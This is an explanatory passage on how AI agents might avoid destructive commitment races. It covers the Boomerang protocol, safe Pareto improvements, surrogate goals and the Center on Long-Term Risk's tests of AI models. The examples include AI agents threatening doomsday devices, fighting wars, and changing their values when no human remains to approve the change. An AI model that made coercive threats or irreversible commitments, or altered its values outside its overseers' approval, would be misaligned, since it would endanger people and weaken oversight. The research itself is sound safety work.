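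### The Boomerang protocol

The Boomerang protocol delays every commitment so that agents can discover clashes before their commitments become final. It relies on a shared registry, such as the Ethereum network or a powerful international body, to establish when each agent published its commitment. The protocol has four rules.

1. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed tentative period. The end of this period is its freeze time, and nobody can bring it forward.
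2. The agent can withdraw the commitment until then. It sends the registry its final decision in sealed form before the freeze time and reveals it afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so the agent has a strong reason to keep it secret.
3. An agent's final decision can depend on another agent's only if the other's commitment freezes first.
4. An agent that committed later can allow an earlier one's decision to depend on its own, but the earlier one may decline.

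Suppose Alice and Bob play Chicken with a tentative period of one minute. Each loses 100 in a crash. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 10, and the one who swerves loses 20. Alice publishes a commitment to go straight after one second. Bob, who hasn't yet seen it, publishes the same commitment a second later. Ordinarily they would crash. Under the protocol, Bob learns that he committed second and submits a sealed decision to withdraw unless Alice does. Alice decides not to withdraw, so she goes straight and he swerves.

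The fourth rule lets them improve on this. Bob offers to stop his car, declare Alice the braver driver and pay her 1 if she withdraws. She will withdraw only if he keeps the offer. Alice ends up with 11 instead of 10, and Bob with −1 instead of −20.

The secrecy rule prevents a second race. If Alice could prove early that she would not withdraw, both drivers would hurry to do so. The protocol is meant to leave only one race, at the beginning.

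In the running example, however, that race decides who gets the 10. If the demander registers its threat first, the target can safely commit to refusing only if the demander withdraws, but it then gives up the 10 whenever the demander doesn't withdraw. If the target registers its refusal first, the demander withdraws and both get 0. So a refuser still has to register first. The race may even speed up, because fear of a clash was one reason agents hesitated.

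The second agent can also ignore the safe option and refuse unconditionally, hoping to frighten the first into withdrawing or to gain a reputation for ruthlessness. A demander that registered first can't see such a refusal in time. It will stand by its threat if it thinks the chance of an unconditional refusal is below one in five, just as it would without the protocol.

The registry has to exist before the commitments do, and agents must find it easier or more convincing to commit there than elsewhere. The protocol's designer considers this the hardest part. Agents will probably be more willing to accept the rules before they know whom the rules will favour, and an agent that already has an advantage is likely to oppose them. The secrecy rule also has a loophole, because an agent could announce its decision and pay a trusted proxy to seal it without giving anyone else what they would need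 to cancel the commitment.

### Keeping the demand and changing the fight

Under the Boomerang protocol, one side usually has to back down. Other proposals leave both sides' demands unchanged and make the fight less destructive. An old precedent is single combat, in which two champions fight in place of two armies.

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, define it as a function *f* that turns each pair of strategies *p* into a new pair *f*(*p*), such that

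U<sub>i</sub>(*f*(*p*)) ≥ U<sub>i</sub>(*p*)

for each party *i* and every *p*, with a strict gain for somebody in at least one case. Agreeing to toss a coin in Chicken does not qualify, because a driver who would otherwise have gone straight while the other swerved is worse off.

Both sides can achieve such an improvement by submitting renegotiation programs that the other side can read. If the other side's program is of a different kind, a renegotiation program follows its owner's original strategy. If both sides use renegotiation programs, each program still makes its original demand. If the demands clash, each then proposes an outcome that is better for both sides. They adopt that outcome if their proposals match, and otherwise the original conflict goes ahead.

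DiGiovanni gives the example of two agents negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50 per cent share, while the other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands, but both propose that each should try to take over without using doomsday devices. They still fight, but neither has to lower its demand or accept the other's idea of fairness.

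### What the 2024 result guarantees

DiGiovanni and colleagues asked whether each side would choose such a program on its own. They let the players hold mistaken beliefs about each other, so the players can clash even when both choose sensibly. In their example, two AI assistants must agree on one of three meeting slots. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both get nothing. This can happen because each may expect the other to yield, and so submit a program that always insists on its favourite slot. If both had added a clause to meet in the third slot after a disagreement, each would have got 1.

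If the other side doesn't respond by bargaining harder, a player that adds the clause does better when the two proposals match and otherwise gets what it would have got anyway. But different players might insist on different improvements, which would bring back the original bargaining problem.

To deal with this, the programs announce sets of acceptable outcomes, and each program can adjust its set to the other's. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an efficient outcome from the overlap, meaning one where neither side can do better without the other doing worse. A player can safely add outcomes that help it, as long as they don't raise the other side's payoff above the least that side could get in any efficient outcome. The other side then gains nothing by narrowing its own set to force one of the added outcomes.

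As a result, each side is guaranteed at least its payoff in the efficient outcome it likes least, which is roughly what it would get by conceding everything. Macé and colleagues give the example of two nations that dispute territory worth 100, where each would lose 50 in a war. Under the guarantee, neither ends up worse off than if it had let the other have the whole territory. Yudkowsky's 2013 scheme for stepping down together has the same guarantee, but it now comes with conditions under which each side would choose to take part.

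The floor can't be higher without stronger assumptions. One nation may be almost sure that the other will propose a fallback that gives the first nation the whole territory, and then the first has no reason to accept less. So the nations can still waste much of what they are bargaining over.

The guarantee also rests on demanding assumptions. The two sides commit independently and at the same time. They know each other's payoffs, can read each other's programs perfectly, and can verify what each program would have done against a different opponent. A player that is indifferent about taking part still takes part. Each side must also believe that the other won't punish it for offering a fallback. The argument is that a punisher would lose access to the fallback and so hurt itself.

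DiGiovanni lists two objections to that argument. First, agents that fear exploitation may avoid studying each other in detail and set their demands using crude facts, such as whether the other side uses safe Pareto improvements at all. An agent that doesn't use them might then bargain harder against those that do. Second, the 2024 algorithm makes its offer too freely, so a counterpart has little to lose by being more aggressive. Making the offer conditional would apparently fix this, but DiGiovanni wanted to check this fix formally.

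Both sides commit at once in this model, so it doesn't settle whether a renegotiation clause has to come first. Each side does have to include the clause in its commitment before that commitment becomes irrevocable. In the running example, the target could add its clause after the demander had bound itself, if the demander's commitment already contained one. This deadline is less strict than the one for refusal, because neither side has to act before the other. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument still holds when the two sides commit at different times, but he was still checking this.

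### When a milder fight invites more threats

Suppose that a third of all targets refuse threats. A demander that commits without looking would lose about 6.7 on average, so it makes no threats. Now suppose everyone adopts a renegotiation clause that reduces the damage of a clash to 10 for the demander and 50 for the target. Nobody would be worse off if the demander still made no threats, but committing now gains it about 3.3 on average, so it starts threatening everyone. Targets, which used to lose nothing, now lose about 23 on average. The clause is a safe improvement for any given pair of strategies, but it changes which strategies the demander wants to use.

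The full guarantee would make this worse. The target's least favourite efficient outcome is to pay the 10, and the demander's is to make no threat, so the guarantee would limit the target's loss to 10 and the demander's to 0. For instance, the target might destroy the 10 instead of handing it over. The demander would then lose nothing by making threats, and a target that refuses would lose as much as one that always pays.

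As with stepping down, a counterpart may therefore take part only if doing so doesn't invite higher demands. DiGiovanni describes two ways to define this condition. Under participation independence, an agent demands what it would have demanded if this counterpart had not taken part. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the counterpart would not take part. The demander in the example meets the first condition because it commits without checking whether its target has the clause, but it fails the second because it would have made no threat if it had known that the target had no clause. A target that insists only on the first condition is still exposed to threats that the clause encouraged.

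An agreement can avoid this problem if it improves every outcome without changing the balance of risks. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses token games to do this. The players agree to make their usual choices with meaningless tokens, and commit in advance to real actions and payments for each result. In one version of Chicken, the agreement changes the payoffs as follows.

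| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The improvement is possible because the second player has another option, which gives the first player 8 and the second player nothing. The second player would choose it only if the first player paid it to. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. Both before and after the agreement, a driver should dare only if the chance that the other will dare is below one in six, so the agreement gives neither driver a reason to become more aggressive.

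No such arrangement exists for the running example, even if the two sides can pay each other. Paying the 10 and making no threat both give the two sides a combined payoff of 0, the highest possible, so neither outcome can improve for one side without getting worse for the other. If those two outcomes must stay the same, the clash must too, because any change to its payoffs would alter the balance of risks.

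Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest solving this by having the players sell an outsider a security that pays out when they clash. In the running example, the demander would then pay the outsider 40 instead of carrying out its threat, and the target would pay the outsider 100, so each would lose exactly what it would have lost in the clash. An outsider who thought the chance of a clash was 5 per cent would pay up to 7 for the security, and the two sides would share the price. This works only if the target can pay the 100 and the players make no other commitments before the sale, because they could raise the price by committing to strategies that make a clash more likely. The security therefore has to be sold before the players commit to the threat and the refusal.

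The players must also agree on which improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Payments made improvements more common and larger, but tended to make it harder to agree on one.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal gives the demander something else to threaten. The target, or the agent it appoints to bargain, starts to care about something it didn't value before, such as a worthless statue. The demander can then threaten the statue, and if the threat fails, the target's original interests are unharmed. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann coined the name in 2017. Oesterheld later generalized it into the theory of safe Pareto improvements.

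The target has to respond to threats against the statue as it would to real ones, and the demander needs a small reason to prefer threatening the statue. Suppose the demander loses 39 by smashing the statue and 40 by carrying out the original threat. The target uses proportional refusal and pays 79 per cent of the time under either threat. The demander is still deterred, because making threats leaves it slightly worse off on average. But against a demander that is committed to its threats whatever the target's policy, the target's average loss falls from about 29 to about 8.

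This leaves the target much better off if it keeps its policy. But its original interests are no longer at risk, so refusing every threat to the statue would serve those interests better. A demander that expects the target to refuse will ignore the statue and make the original threat.

The order of the target's own decisions therefore matters. If it adopts the surrogate goal first, it already cares about the statue when it decides how often to give in. If it fixes its bargaining policy first, knowing that it will adopt the goal later, it can be stubborn without risking anything it cares about at the time. DiGiovanni gives this as a reason to think that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making its other bargaining commitments. The demander also has to learn of the goal before committing to the original threat, so the deadline for adopting the goal is much like the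 deadline for adopting a policy of refusal.

A forum commenter showed how this can also lead to a race. A caravan commits to treating toy guns exactly like real ones, so that bandits will bring toy guns and nobody will get shot. If the caravan first decides how hard to resist, it will choose to resist more, because it expects toy guns. But if the bandits' decision comes first in logical time, they can refuse to use toy guns against a caravan that resists more, which gives the caravan a reason not to. If each side thinks its own decision comes first, the caravan resists more and the bandits bring real guns.

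Surrogate goals may have a practical advantage over renegotiation. If a counterpart could confirm that the target had adopted the new goal and left all the bargaining to the agent that holds it, the counterpart would not have to work out what the target would have demanded in other circumstances. DiGiovanni treats this as a question for further research. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) addresses the same difficulty differently, by studying cases where the players can credibly reveal how they would have played without an agreement.

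### The 2026 agenda and its tests of AI models

DiGiovanni, who leads the agenda at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default. But he worries that the systems or the people overseeing them might rule this out beforehand by mistake. For example, a developer might forbid its AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. An exception for that case would preserve the option at little risk.

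The agenda has three parts. The first is to test current models for behaviour that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. The second is to study when agents would choose to take part in these improvements and how early decisions could prevent them from doing so, and to use the findings to make a case to AI companies. The third is to prepare AI assistants to do some of the research, although DiGiovanni found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even when he gave them a lot of background.

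The tests check for models that endorse irreversible commitments, including ones a user has asked for, or that fail to suggest a safe Pareto improvement where one would clearly help. They also check for plain reasoning errors, overconfidence on disputed questions, and commitments that models make without seeking relevant information when they had time to. The plan is to start with conversations, then move on to simulated crises and negotiations between AI agents.

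This testing is at an early stage. In its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the Center on Long-Term Risk said that it had posted a brief report on its first tests of whether models would make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements, and that a staff shortage was holding up the agenda. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, gives a workflow for further tests and a rough account of which failures are unambiguous. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page also lists plans for 2027 and a post on why an agent might expect to do better by staying out of such improvements. The post covers higher demands, disagreement over which improvement to use, and whether taking part or staying out would signal how aggressive an agent is.

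One commenter on the agenda asked why powerful AI systems would not work all this out for themselves, and what tests of current models could show about them. DiGiovanni answered that safety researchers often study current systems to prepare for more dangerous ones, and that early mistakes could remove the option before more capable systems could use it. He accepts that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and that the results may not carry over to future models. He also warns that trying to correct the failures could have large unintended effects. For instance, a model that learns to delay commitments might also delay adopting a surrogate goal until it was too late to work.
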